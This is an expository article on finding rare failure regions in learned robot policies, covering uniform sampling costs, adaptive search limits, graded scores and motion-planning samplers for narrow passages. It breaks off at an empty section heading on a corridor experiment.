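# Finding Rare Failure Regions in Learned Robot Policies: Random, Adaptive, Multi-Resolution and Planner-Style Search

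## The search problem: policies, scenarios and failure regions

A learned robot policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. Engineers train such policies on human demonstrations or by trial and error, and evaluate them mainly by running them. Each run, called a rollout, begins from a chosen start and ends in success, failure or timeout. A policy that succeeds in thousands of rollouts can still fail almost every time in a few situations, such as when a heavy, slippery object lies at the edge of the table. An average success rate hides these failures.

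Methods for finding such situations come from motion planning, the testing of control software, rare-event statistics and, more recently, robot learning. They differ in how they pick the next test. Uniform random sampling draws each test independently and evenly from the allowed range. Adaptive search uses earlier results to decide where to test next. Multi-resolution search tries coarse choices first and refines some of them. Planner-style search grows a tree of simulated states, as a motion planner does when it looks for a path.

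### The outcome function and the failure region

Suppose a robot arm must pick up an object and set it down on a marked spot. Before each rollout, the tester sets the object's mass, friction and position. These settings make up a scenario, $\theta$, and their allowed ranges define the scenario space, $\Theta$. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a company preprint, reports a simulated test of nearly this form, with masses from 0.05 to 2 kg, friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.2, and six further parameters such as size, shape and number of obstacles. A rollout succeeded if the object came to rest within 3 cm of the target. It failed if the gripper missed the object, the object slipped out on the way, the arm hit something else, or 15 seconds ran out. The arm followed a script, but the same test can be run on a learned policy.

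Suppose for now that a given scenario always produces the same result. The test is then a function

$$y(\theta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rollout fails}\\ 0 & \text{if it succeeds}\end{cases}$$

and the failure region is the set $F=\{\theta\in\Theta : y(\theta)=1\}$. If scenarios come from a distribution with density $\mu$, the failure probability is the share of that distribution lying inside $F$:

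$$p=\int_\Theta y(\theta)\,\mu(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The tester has no formula for $F$ and can only evaluate $y$ at individual points, each of which requires a rollout. In Kim's simulator, a rollout took between 1 and 15 seconds, and one workstation ran 30,000 of them in 14 hours.

Failures do cluster in real policies. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy on a simulated task with a nut and a peg, running 50 rollouts from each of 80 combinations of nut position and angle. The policy succeeded 86% of the time, but the hardest 20 starts produced 94.8% of the failures. It failed a little over half the time from those starts and about 1% of the time from the other 60. The training data covered the starts evenly, so gaps in the data do not explain the pattern. Still, a region of this size is easy to find, because twenty rollouts from uniformly drawn starts would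 include at least one failure about 95% of the time. Search methods begin to matter when the region takes up a thousandth or a millionth of the space.

Some scenarios inside $\Theta$ are broken or impossible and should not count as policy failures. For the simulated benchmark *FailPoint-X* (2026), a policy-independent check accepted only 437 of 500 sampled starts. A second check replayed each accepted start with the robot standing still and flagged 51 of the 437 as unstable. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched for failures of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They ran four rollouts per scenario and, if all four failed, scored the scenario zero, as though the policy had no trouble with it. This steers the search away from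 impossible scenarios, but also from some that are possible and very hard for the policy. If the policy fails a scenario 90% of the time, it will fail all four rollouts about two times in three, and the scenario will then score zero.

### Noisy outcomes

The assumption that a scenario always gives the same result rarely holds for current policies, many of which sample their actions at random. In one experiment in *TapSampling* (2026), the researchers let a manipulation policy retry each failed subtask once from a clean reset, and 39.5% of the failures became successes. So the outcome function has to give way to a failure rate at each scenario,

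$$q(\theta)=\Pr[\text{the rollout fails}\mid\theta],$$

which is also how Zhao and colleagues set up their problem. The failure region now needs a threshold $\tau$ chosen by the tester, $F_\tau=\{\theta : q(\theta)\ge\tau\}$. Kim put the boundary where success and failure are equally likely, which corresponds to $\tau=0.5$. The failure probability becomes $p=\int_\Theta q(\theta)\,\mu(\theta)\,d\theta$.

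With noise, $p$ no longer measures the size of the failure region. A policy that fails 1% of the time in every scenario has $p=0.01$ and, at $\tau=0.5$, no failure region at all. A policy that always fails in 1% of scenarios and never elsewhere has the same $p$. Choosing scenarios well can make failures of the second policy much easier to find, but it doesn't help with the first because every scenario is equally likely to produce a failure.

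Noise also means that each scenario needs more rollouts. If the true failure rate is 10%, four rollouts will show no failures about 66% of the time. Fifty rollouts per scenario, the number Ankile and colleagues used, estimate a failure rate near one half with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but 4,000 rollouts then cover only 80 scenarios.

### Uniform draws and conditions of use

Any claim about $p$ depends on $\mu$. Testers use at least two kinds of $\mu$, one that spreads tests evenly over the allowed range and another that imitates the conditions in which the robot will work.

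Suppose the arm drops every object with a friction coefficient below 0.1 and handles all the rest. A uniform draw over Kim's range of 0.05 to 1.2 lands in this failure region $F$ 4.3% of the time. Kim drew friction uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where the same region takes up 22% of the range, so "uniform" means little unless the tester states the scale. The failure probability $p$ also depends on where the arm works. In a warehouse full of cardboard boxes, perhaps one object in 100,000 is that slippery, while on a line that handles oiled metal parts it might be half of them. For the same region $F$, $p$ would then range from about 0.00001 to 0.5.

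In Kim's experiments, the reported success rate depended on how the rollouts were sampled. The controller for one robot arm succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 rollouts sampled evenly across the space, and in 63.9% of another 10,000 concentrated where the earlier results suggested success rates between 30% and 70%. Neither figure predicts the arm's success rate in a particular factory.

Sampling scenarios uniformly has an advantage over sampling them as they occur in everyday use when the goal is to find failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, expect failures to occur in conditions that are rare in everyday use. If they are right, a tester who imitates everyday use will run most rollouts in situations that the policy already handles. But a failure count from uniform samples can't be used to estimate risk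 in use without the distribution of everyday conditions.

### Scenarios, disturbance sequences and reset

So far the tester has set everything before the rollout starts. A tester can also interfere while the robot is moving, by nudging the object, adding noise to the camera image or, for a self-driving car, steering another vehicle. These inputs form a disturbance sequence $x=(x_1,\dots,x_T)$, with one entry per time step. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem formally for this case, where cyber-physical systems are software-controlled machines such as robots, cars and aircraft. A function $f$ maps the disturbance sequence to a sequence of states $s=f(x)$, and the rollout fails if $s$ violates a stated requirement $\psi$.

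The two searches differ greatly in size. With ten values each for mass, friction and position, the arm has 1,000 scenarios. Kim's controller issued 20 commands a second for up to 15 seconds, which makes up to 300 steps. Even if a tester can only push or not push at each step, 300 steps allow $2^{300}$ sequences, or about $10^{90}$. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the rollout.

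The distinction can disappear mathematically. Dietrich and colleagues treat an unknown constant such as mass as a state variable that never changes, which makes it part of the starting state, and a tester can write a disturbance sequence as one very long scenario. The distinction still matters in practice because a policy can be more sensitive to one kind of input than the other. In the tests in *HLO-AMP* (2026), a learned policy for a mobile robot that carries boxes lost half its success rate when the researchers tripled the range of box masses, but kept 98% of it when they tripled the strength of pushes on the box. Those pushes were a scaled-up version of the training disturbances, so the tests don't show how the policy would handle a push timed to do the most damage.

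Where the long search is manageable, it is because of reset, the ability to start a simulation from a chosen intermediate state. Suppose a nudge two seconds into the rollout leaves the object hanging from the gripper by one corner. With reset, a tester can save that state and try fifty different continuations from it. Formally, the simulator then offers a single step $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,x_t)$ from any saved state $s_t$, so the search can build its sequences one step at a time and reuse promising beginnings.

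Corso and colleagues note that without reset, the tester can return to the same point by replaying the same disturbances from the start. Ten thousand one-step continuations from an average depth of 150 steps then take about 1.5 million simulated steps, compared with 10,000 with reset. Replay also works only if the rollout repeats exactly. *Retriever* (2026) explains that a policy that samples its actions can be rewritten as a deterministic function of its input and a string of random bits, so the tester has to log either those bits or the policy's outputs and feed them back in. This does not guarantee that the graphics processor's arithmetic will match to the last digit, and when an object is about to slip, a difference that small may change the outcome.

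A physical robot can rarely be returned to the middle of a motion, and returning it to the start takes effort. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used displays to help reproduce the initial conditions in its hardware trials, which made each rollout slower, and ran 50 rollouts per task, policy and condition. The researchers still expected some errors in placement and scoring. Most search methods that need thousands of rollouts are therefore run in simulation.

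### Three aims

Testers may search for failures with different aims, and a method that works for one aim can be useless for another.

The simplest aim is to find one failure. This is called falsification, and the search stops at the first $x$ or $\theta$ that makes the system violate its requirement. The natural measure of performance is the number of rollouts before that first failure. A common refinement is to search for the most probable failure under a model of the disturbances, which is the goal of *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a framework for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance and autonomous cars.

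An engineer who wants to repair the policy needs many different failures. Methods built for falsification do badly here because they tend to converge on one failure, often the most extreme or the most likely, while the failures as a whole may form several separate clusters, as *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out. Five hundred dropped objects may all be instances of the same failure. In Kim's evenly spread tests of the arm with a two-fingered gripper, slipping accounted for only 26.6% of the failures, and the rest were timeouts, collisions and missed grasps. To search for variety, someone has to choose a definition of "different". Zhao and colleagues compressed the network's internal activity at the start of each rollout to two numbers and divided the resulting space into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Their search tries to maximise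 the sum, over all cells, of the highest failure rate found in each, so near-copies of a failure in the same cell add nothing to the total.

Estimating $p$ is a separate task that requires a stated distribution $\mu$ and, for every test, a known relation between the probability that the tester drew it and the probability that it would occur in use. The fraction of tests that fail in an adaptive search is not an estimate of $p$, because the search is designed to favor tests that are likely to fail.

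The survey by Corso and colleagues divides the field slightly differently, into falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation, and doesn't list variety as a separate task. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation can cover all three tasks, since estimating the distribution of failures also finds individual failures and shows which are most likely. That is true, but a tester who needs a single counterexample quickly has little reason to estimate the whole distribution.

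### Black boxes and the four families of search

Nearly all of these methods treat the policy and the simulator as a black box, meaning that the tester chooses inputs and observes the results without using the internals. They do this mainly because the systems are large. Engineers can prove properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but according to Corso and colleagues such proofs are generally out of reach for networks with millions or billions of parameters. The simulator is often a large piece of software too, with no convenient equations to analyse. Secrecy is another reason. The Stanford AI Lab account of the survey describes a search on an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state and controlled it only through a random seed. This arrangement may suit companies unwilling to expose their system.

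A black-box search that finds no failures raises confidence in the policy, by an amount that depends on how and where it searched, but it cannot prove that the failure region is empty. These searches are not always fully black-box. The grid used by Zhao and colleagues relies on activity inside the network, although their search never analyses how the network computes its actions.

Corso and colleagues sort the search algorithms into four families, largely by the information that each one needs.

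- **Black-box optimisation** treats the whole disturbance sequence as one list of numbers and adjusts it to lower a cost, often a robustness score that measures how far a run was from violating the requirement. The simulator has to return only that score.
- **Path planning** builds the sequence step by step and steers the simulation toward states it has not yet visited, most often with rapidly-exploring random trees. It needs access to the simulator's state and either reset or exact replay.
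- **Reinforcement learning** trains an adversary, a second policy that picks the next disturbance from the current state. It copes well with randomness and can manage with restarts from the beginning, but it may use up a great many rollouts.
- **Importance sampling** draws tests from a distribution tilted toward failure and then reweights the results to recover $p$.

Uniform random sampling is the baseline that all four families must outperform. Multi-resolution search appears in more than one family. The path planners in the survey include Las Vegas tree search, which tries long and extreme inputs before short and fine ones, and the optimisers include a simulated-annealing method that adjusts the number of time steps in its input.

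## Theory: what uniform sampling costs and what adaptation needs

The number of tests uniform random sampling needs to find a failure depends only on the failure probability $p$. For adaptive search, it depends on how much we learn from each test about where the failures are, which in the worst case is almost nothing.

### The number of uniform tests

Suppose a tester draws scenarios independently and uniformly and runs one rollout from each. Every rollout succeeds with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ of them succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. To see at least one failure with confidence $1-\delta$, the tester needs $(1-p)^N\le\delta$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

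$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

For $p=0.0001$ and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), $N$ is 29,956. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so 95% confidence requires roughly $3/p$ tests. The first failure takes $1/p$, or 10,000, tests on average, but there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 tests.

A machine as fast as Kim's workstation can find a one-in-10,000 failure overnight, but would need about two months to find a one-in-a-million failure.

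The formula also holds when outcomes are noisy, because $p$ is the average failure rate across scenarios. With noisy outcomes, the tester has a reason to draw a new scenario for each test, since a scenario that has just succeeded is no more likely than average to fail on a second try, and may be less likely.

By the same formula, if $N$ rollouts produce no failures, then $p$ is at most $1-\delta^{1/N}$ with confidence $1-\delta$. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this bound to policies trained by reinforcement learning and finds that about 45 rollouts without a failure certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. If one rollout fails, the requirement rises to 77 rollouts. Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes 23,025 rollouts without a failure.

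### Volume and effective dimension

If outcomes are deterministic and the draws are uniform, $p$ is the share of the scenario space that the failure region fills. The number of parameters affects how many draws are needed to find a failure only by changing this share. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in their monograph *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, trace the argument to work by Brooks in 1958.

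If we rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and the policy fails only when each of $k$ parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range, the failure region has volume $0.1^k$.

| Parameters that must be in the right tenth | Volume of the failure region | Uniform tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | about 300 million |

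With four parameters, the region is a four-dimensional cube of side 0.1, so small that uniform sampling needs many tests to find it. But if the tester varies eight parameters and the failure depends on only two of them, say friction and mass, the region has side 0.1 in those two and spans the full range of the other six. It therefore still fills 1% of the space, and 299 tests are enough. A cube-shaped region that depended on all eight parameters would have to span 56% of every range to fill 1% of the space.

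A problem like the friction-and-mass one has low effective dimension. Random sampling benefits from this even when the tester doesn't know which parameters matter, a point that *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) credits to Bergstra and Bengio. A regular grid does not benefit in the same way. With two values for each of eight parameters, a grid has 256 points but only four different combinations of friction and mass, so it tests at most four of the 100 squares of side 0.1 in the friction-mass plane. If the policy fails in one of those squares, 256 random draws give 256 different combinations and find the failing square with probability 92%.

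Some robot policies seem to be sensitive to only a few of the things that testers vary. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose manipulation policies, success stayed between 90% and 100% under changes in shadows and color temperature and a 500-fold change in light intensity, but it often required the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position. The box-carrying policy in *HLO-AMP*, which coped well with pushes, was even more sensitive to the box's dimensions than to its mass. In Kim's tests of a scripted arm, friction had about twice the effect of mass, while the number of obstacles, the object's shape and its off-center weight had no significant effect.

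These studies measure what drives failures on average, and most of the failures they describe are common. A rare failure may depend on a combination of factors that barely affects the average. Even in Kim's data, the number of obstacles had no significant effect by itself but had a small effect in combination with mass. The results therefore make it plausible, but don't establish, that rare failures also have low effective dimension.

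The actual dimension of a disturbance sequence can be far larger than its effective dimension. Suppose the tester sets the strength of a push at each of 300 steps. If the robot falls whenever three particular pushes are each in a particular tenth of their range, the failure region has volume 0.001 and is easy to find. If all 300 pushes have to be in a particular tenth, the volume is $10^{-300}$, and no feasible number of uniform samples will find it. A similar argument applies in motion planning, where the difficulty depends on the volumes of certain parts of the robot's free space.

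### The limit on adaptation

An adaptive search can do better than uniform sampling only if earlier test results help predict later ones. As an example where they don't, suppose the scenario space is divided into $M$ cells. The policy fails in exactly one cell, which is equally likely to be any of them, and each test shows only whether the policy passed or failed.

Take any deterministic search that never repeats a cell. Until it finds the failure, every result it receives is a pass. It has no varying information to react to, so its choices follow an order that someone could have written down before the first test: $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_M$. The failing cell is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, and the average number of tests is therefore

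$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}k=\frac{M+1}{2}.$$

A search that makes random choices amounts to picking one of these deterministic searches at random, so its average is the same. No rule for choosing the next test does better on average than going through the cells in a random order. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, prove this for the "needle in the haystack" problem.

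For the four-dimensional cube, $M$ is 10,000, and a search that never repeats a cell takes 5,000.5 tests on average. Independent random draws take 10,000 on average because they sometimes return to a cell that has already passed. Remembering past tests therefore avoids about half the tests, and no other method can avoid more.

*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reports a theorem that a tester who knows the failure region's size, shape and orientation, but not its location, still needs at least half as many tests on average as random sampling with repeats. This holds even for the best strategy, a regular grid of tests. The paper's method comes close to this twofold limit. It draws several candidate tests at random and runs the one farthest from all previous tests. On most of 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, it needed 30% to 50% fewer tests than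 random sampling to find the first failure.

Latin hypercube sampling, which Kim used for the evenly spread tests, also spaces tests out. For $n$ tests, it divides each parameter's range into $n$ equal intervals and places exactly one test in each. If a policy fails only in the lowest ten-thousandth of the friction range, whatever the other parameters are, 10,000 such tests are certain to include a failure. This guarantee doesn't hold when the failure depends on several parameters, because most combinations of intervals remain untested.

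### No free lunch

The single-cell proof is closely related to a much more general result. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) shows that all search methods, including random search, perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of values to the points of a finite search space. This holds if we count only the distinct points each method tests.

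An average over all assignments is a poor model of rare failures, because when the only values are pass and fail, about half the cells fail in a typical assignment and any search would find a failure within the first few tests. But Wolpert and Macready point out that their result also holds when averaged over all rearrangements of one fixed list of values. A list of $M-1$ passes and one failure gives the single-cell problem.

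Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set always produces another function in the set.

Real policies are unlikely to meet this condition. An arm that drops an object with a friction coefficient of 0.08 will probably drop a similar one at 0.07. Shuffling the results would scatter these failures over the whole friction range, which no engineer would expect of a real policy. Igel and Toussaint likewise conclude that the problem classes that arise in practice are probably not closed under permutation. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that searching near good points can beat blind search when neighboring points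 tend to have similar scores.

A particular adaptive method won't necessarily beat random sampling. Wolpert and Macready stress that the existence of structure alone does not justify choosing one method over another. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. They also warn against generalizing from a method's performance on a few sample problems. That warning applies to most experiments that compare ways of finding policy failures.

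### A score that leads to the failure

Suppose each test returns a score as well as a pass or fail. For the robot arm, the score might be the smallest margin during the rollout between the force holding the object and the force at which it would slip. The policy fails in the same four-dimensional cube of side 0.1. The cube lies inside a basin of side 0.5, where the score falls steadily toward the cube's center. Outside the basin, the score is flat.

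To keep the counting simple, let the basin be one of the 16 boxes made by halving each of the four ranges.

1. The tester draws scenarios at random until the score differs from its flat value. The basin has volume $0.5^4=1/16$, so this takes 16 tests on average.
2. The tester cuts the basin in half along each dimension, which gives 16 cells of side 0.25, and tests the center of each. The best score belongs to the cell that contains the center of the failing cube.
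3. The tester cuts that cell into 16 cells of side 0.125, tests their centers and again keeps the best.
4. A final cut gives 16 cells of side 0.0625. The center of the best one is at most 0.03125 away from the cube's center in each dimension. The cube extends 0.05 in each direction, so this test must fail.

The total is about $16+3\times16=64$ tests, compared with an average of 10,000 for uniform random sampling. To find the failure with 95% confidence, the tester needs 47 random tests for the basin and 95 tests in all. Uniform sampling needs 29,956 for the same confidence.

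Halving needs fewer tests because each test provides more information. Finding one cell among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. At the start, testing a single cell yields about 0.0015 bits on average, because the cell will almost certainly pass. A round of halving picks one cell out of 16, which yields 4 bits for 16 tests, or 0.25 bits per test.

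Halving also works well for smaller failure regions. If the cube's side shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, uniform sampling needs 100 million tests on average. As long as the basin stays the same size, the halving search needs three more rounds, for a total of 112 tests.

*Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* (2026) defines a near-optimality dimension to measure how well this kind of search suits a given score. The dimension describes how fast the number of cells containing nearly optimal points grows as the partition becomes finer. If it is zero, the number of promising cells the search has to examine at each level stays bounded. Any score that changes like a power of the distance to its best point has a dimension of zero under the standard partition. The dimension depends on both the score and the partition, so a partition that suits one score may suit another poorly.

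Even with a perfect score, the search can take much more work than the four-dimensional example suggests. Halving every range in $d$ dimensions creates $2^d$ cells per round, which is 256 for eight parameters and about a million for twenty. The tester also has to find the basin by chance. If the basin's side were 0.2 instead of 0.5, finding it would take 625 random tests on average. If the basin were no larger than the cube, the score would not reduce the number of tests needed.

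If the score is noisy, one lucky result could send the search into the wrong cell. Running each test in the example ten times would raise the total to about 640 rollouts, still far below 10,000.

### Where usable information comes from

To do better than the single-cell limit, a tester can use a graded score, the tendency of failures to cluster, or data from related policies.

Graded scores usually come from the requirement. If a car must not hit a pedestrian, the smallest distance between them during the rollout shows how close the policy came to failing. Corso and colleagues describe a similar requirement for aircraft, which must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A rollout in which two aircraft pass 600 feet apart at the same altitude meets the requirement, but it suggests where to search next.

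Clustering matters most after the first failure. Suppose a tester has found one point in the four-dimensional cube. A box that reaches 0.1 in every direction from that point contains the whole cube, and the cube fills one sixteenth of the box. Finding another failure therefore takes 16 tests on average when sampling inside the box, compared with 10,000 when sampling over the whole space. These extra failures help to map the region, though they may all have the same cause.

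Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which software errors produced such connected failure regions. In one study of control functions for nuclear reactors, nearly every error did. Those programs were written by people and took numerical inputs. Whether the failures of neural networks cluster in the same way has to be tested, but Ankile and colleagues found uneven failure rates across starting positions, which suggests that at least some do.

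Testers can use the failures of related policies to decide where to begin. Learning from weaker policies is based on the idea that an earlier version of a policy may fail more often than the current one but in some of the same places. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, found that using knowledge from earlier validation tasks reduced the number of samples needed for new ones. In the four-dimensional example, if the old failures narrowed the search to 1% of the space and the new failure region lay inside it, sampling only there would take 100 tests on average to find a failure.

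### Flat and misleading scores

When the score is flat outside the failure region, the search is back to the single-cell problem. This can happen even with a score that looks graded. For example, the score might be the distance between the object and its target at the end of the rollout. If the policy places the object within a millimeter of the target unless it drops the object, the score is almost the same for every rollout without a drop. Small random differences between rollouts may then lead the search to places unrelated to the failure.

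A misleading score is worse for search than a flat one. Droste and colleagues describe a trap problem that scores each string of zeros and ones by its number of ones, except for one hidden string, which has the highest score. Typical search methods move toward the string of all ones and get stuck there. If the hidden string has few ones, they take much longer on average to find it than random search does. A tester could create such a trap by using a score that rises with every added push. The search would then move toward constant pushing, even if the robot falls only after two light pushes at specific moments.

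A robustness score that combines several measurements can be misleading because, as Corso and colleagues note, the variables with the largest numerical values can dominate it. If a requirement limits both a force in newtons and a tilt in radians, a change of 5 newtons will count for more than a change of 0.1 radians, even if the tilt is what makes the robot fall.

A tester can limit the harm from bad guidance by still drawing half the tests uniformly. If the score or the data from related policies turns out to be useless, finding the cube takes 20,000 tests on average, instead of 10,000 with uniform sampling alone. If old failures correctly identify the 1% of the space that contains the cube, it takes about 200, instead of 100 with every test drawn from that 1%.

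## Motion planning: why narrow passages defeat uniform sampling

Motion planners search for a path instead of a failure, but many also sample points and run a yes-or-no check on each. This is fast when the robot has plenty of room but can be extremely slow when every path leads through a small gap.

### Configuration space and free space

A configuration is a list of numbers that specifies where every part of the robot is. For an arm with six joints, these can be the six joint angles, so each configuration is a point in a six-dimensional configuration space, $C$. A rigid object that can move and turn freely also needs six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. The free space, $F$, is the set of configurations in which the robot hits neither an obstacle nor itself. Planning a motion means finding a continuous curve inside $F$ from the start to the goal.

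For many robots, computing the exact shape of $F$ would take far too long, but checking a single configuration for collisions is fast, so sampling-based planners rely only on these checks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the collision detector as a black box. The detector has the same role here as the rollout in policy testing.

### Roadmaps

A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) is a graph of free configurations joined by simple collision-free moves. Hsu, Latombe and Kurniawati, in *On the Probabilistic Foundations of Probabilistic Roadmap Planning*, analyse a basic version:

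1. Draw a configuration uniformly from $C$.
2. If it is free, add it to the graph as a node.
3. Join it by an edge to every other node that it can reach along a straight line inside $F$.
4. Repeat until the graph has $N$ nodes.

To answer a query, the planner connects the start and the goal to nearby parts of the graph, then searches the graph for a route from start to goal. The same graph can serve many queries in the same environment.

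Any path the planner returns is correct, but the planner can fail in two ways. It may be unable to connect the start or the goal to any node because the roadmap covers $F$ poorly. Or it may connect both and wrongly report that no path exists, because the roadmap is in separate pieces even though the free space is connected.

### Rapidly-exploring random trees

A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) is built for a single query and grows outward from the start. Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki (2023), in *Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, a comparative review, give the basic loop:

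1. Draw a random configuration from $C$, free or not.
2. Find the node of the tree that is nearest to it.
3. From that node, move a short distance toward the random configuration.
4. If the move stays inside $F$, add its end point to the tree.

The second step makes the tree grow toward large unexplored areas. Suppose the robot can move along a line from 0 to 1, and the tree has 11 nodes spaced 0.01 apart between 0 and 0.1. The node at 0.1 is the nearest one to every sample above 0.095, so the planner extends it 90.5% of the time. In general, the planner picks a node with probability proportional to the size of its Voronoi region, the set of points closer to that node than to any other. Nodes at the edge of the explored area have the largest regions, so the planner extends them most often.

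Some robots cannot move in a straight line toward an arbitrary configuration because of their speed and momentum. For these robots, the planner can apply a randomly chosen control at the nearest node and simulate the result. This treats the dynamics as a black box too, which is one reason researchers could later use RRTs to test controllers.

### Coverage and connection

Hsu and colleagues use visibility to explain when roadmaps work well. Two configurations "see" each other if the straight line between them lies inside the free space $F$. The set $V(q)$ contains all points that $q$ sees, and $V(M)$ contains all points that at least one point in a set $M$ sees. The definitions below assume that $F$ is connected, and $\mathrm{vol}$ stands for volume.

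The free space is **ε-good** if every point in it sees at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$\mathrm{vol}(V(q))\ge\varepsilon\,\mathrm{vol}(F)\quad\text{for all } q\in F .$$

For a subset $G$ of the free space, the **β-lookout** contains the points of $G$ that see at least a fraction $\beta$ of what lies outside $G$:

$$\beta\text{-lookout}(G)=\{q\in G:\ \mathrm{vol}(V(q)\setminus G)\ge\beta\,\mathrm{vol}(F\setminus G)\}.$$

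The free space is **(ε, α, β)-expansive** if it is ε-good and, for every set of points $M$,

$$\mathrm{vol}\big(\beta\text{-lookout}(V(M))\big)\ge\alpha\,\mathrm{vol}(V(M)) .$$

Whatever part of the free space a roadmap already covers, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the points in that part each see at least a fraction $\beta$ of the rest. A convex free space has $\varepsilon=\alpha=\beta=1$, because every point sees every other.

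Hsu and colleagues restate two earlier theorems that connect these numbers to the two kinds of failure. If $F$ is ε-good, the chance that the roadmap leaves more than a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of $F$ unseen falls exponentially with the number of nodes. If $F$ is also expansive, the chance that the roadmap has more connected pieces than $F$ falls exponentially too. The planner needs fewer nodes when the three numbers are larger.

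Their example of a hard problem is a free space made of two rectangular chambers joined by a narrow corridor. For illustration, let each chamber be a square of side 1, and let the corridor be 0.5 long and 0.03 wide, running between the middles of two facing walls.

Coverage is easy to achieve. Every point in a chamber is visible from any node in that chamber, so one node in each leaves at most the corridor unseen, which is 0.7% of the free space. About 10% of the free space is visible from the points with the worst view, halfway along the corridor, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the roadmap may leave up to 5% unseen. One node in each chamber is therefore enough, and it takes about three free samples on average to get both.

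Connecting the chambers takes longer. A point in the left chamber sees a useful share of the other side only if it is almost in line with the corridor. For $\beta=0.05$, about 4% of the chamber qualifies, so $\alpha$ is at most about 0.04. If we draw one point at random in each chamber, the straight line between them is unobstructed with probability $3w^2$, where $w$ is the width of the corridor. For $w=0.03$, that is 0.27%. With $n$ nodes in each chamber there are $n^2$ pairs, so we need about 19 nodes per chamber to expect one direct link, or 58 if $w=0.01$. A node inside the corridor can also link the chambers, but few samples land there.

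An RRT has trouble with the same corridor. Once the tree has filled the left chamber, most samples from the right chamber make the planner extend the nearest node straight into the wall, because only about 3% of them are level with the opening. The planner's bias toward large unexplored areas helps in open space, but here it causes most attempts to fail.

The definitions use ratios of volumes, not the number of dimensions. According to Hsu and colleagues, this is why roadmaps often work for robots with many joints. In a shorter version of the paper, *On the Probabilistic Foundations of Probabilistic Roadmaps*, they add that narrow passages rarely arise by accident, since small random changes to the obstacles tend to close or widen them. But engineers create them on purpose whenever they design parts that fit closely together, and assembly and disassembly remain the hardest problems for motion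 planners.

### Sampling near walls and inside gaps

If only a small part of the free space has poor visibility, a planner can put more of its samples there. Hsu and colleagues note that this requires an assumption about the shape of $F$. Without one, uniform sampling is the best a planner can do, much as in the single-cell problem.

Connectivity expansion uses the results of earlier samples. The planner first builds a roadmap from uniform samples and records which nodes often fail to connect to their neighbors. It then samples more densely around those nodes. In policy testing, this would be called adaptive search.

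The Gaussian sampler does not learn from earlier samples. It assumes that poor visibility occurs near the boundary of the free space, and it finds the boundary with pairs of points:

1. Draw a configuration at random.
2. Draw a second one at a random distance from it, where the distance follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. If exactly one of the two is free, keep that one as a node. Otherwise discard both.

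In the two-chamber example, the walls have a total length of 8.94, of which the corridor accounts for 1.0. If the pairs are short compared with the corridor's width, about 11% of the nodes will lie in the corridor, up from 0.7% with uniform sampling. This share barely changes as the corridor narrows. But the sampler has to discard many pairs to get each node, and the other 89% of the nodes lie along chamber walls, where most are of little use. The sampler also needs a suitable distance between the two points in a pair. If that distance is much greater than the corridor's width, a pair that starts in the corridor will often end inside a wall, but pairs from deep inside the obstacles will also reach the corridor, and the samples will no longer follow the walls closely.

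The bridge test concentrates samples in gaps rather than along walls. The planner draws a configuration at random and, if it is in collision, draws another nearby. If that is also in collision, the planner checks the midpoint between them and keeps it if it is free. The three points form a bridge with its ends in obstacles and its middle in free space. A single flat wall produces no such bridges, so the test places no samples in the open middle of a chamber or along most of its boundary, though it places some near corners. The planner therefore needs other samples to cover the open areas.

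### The corridor experiment

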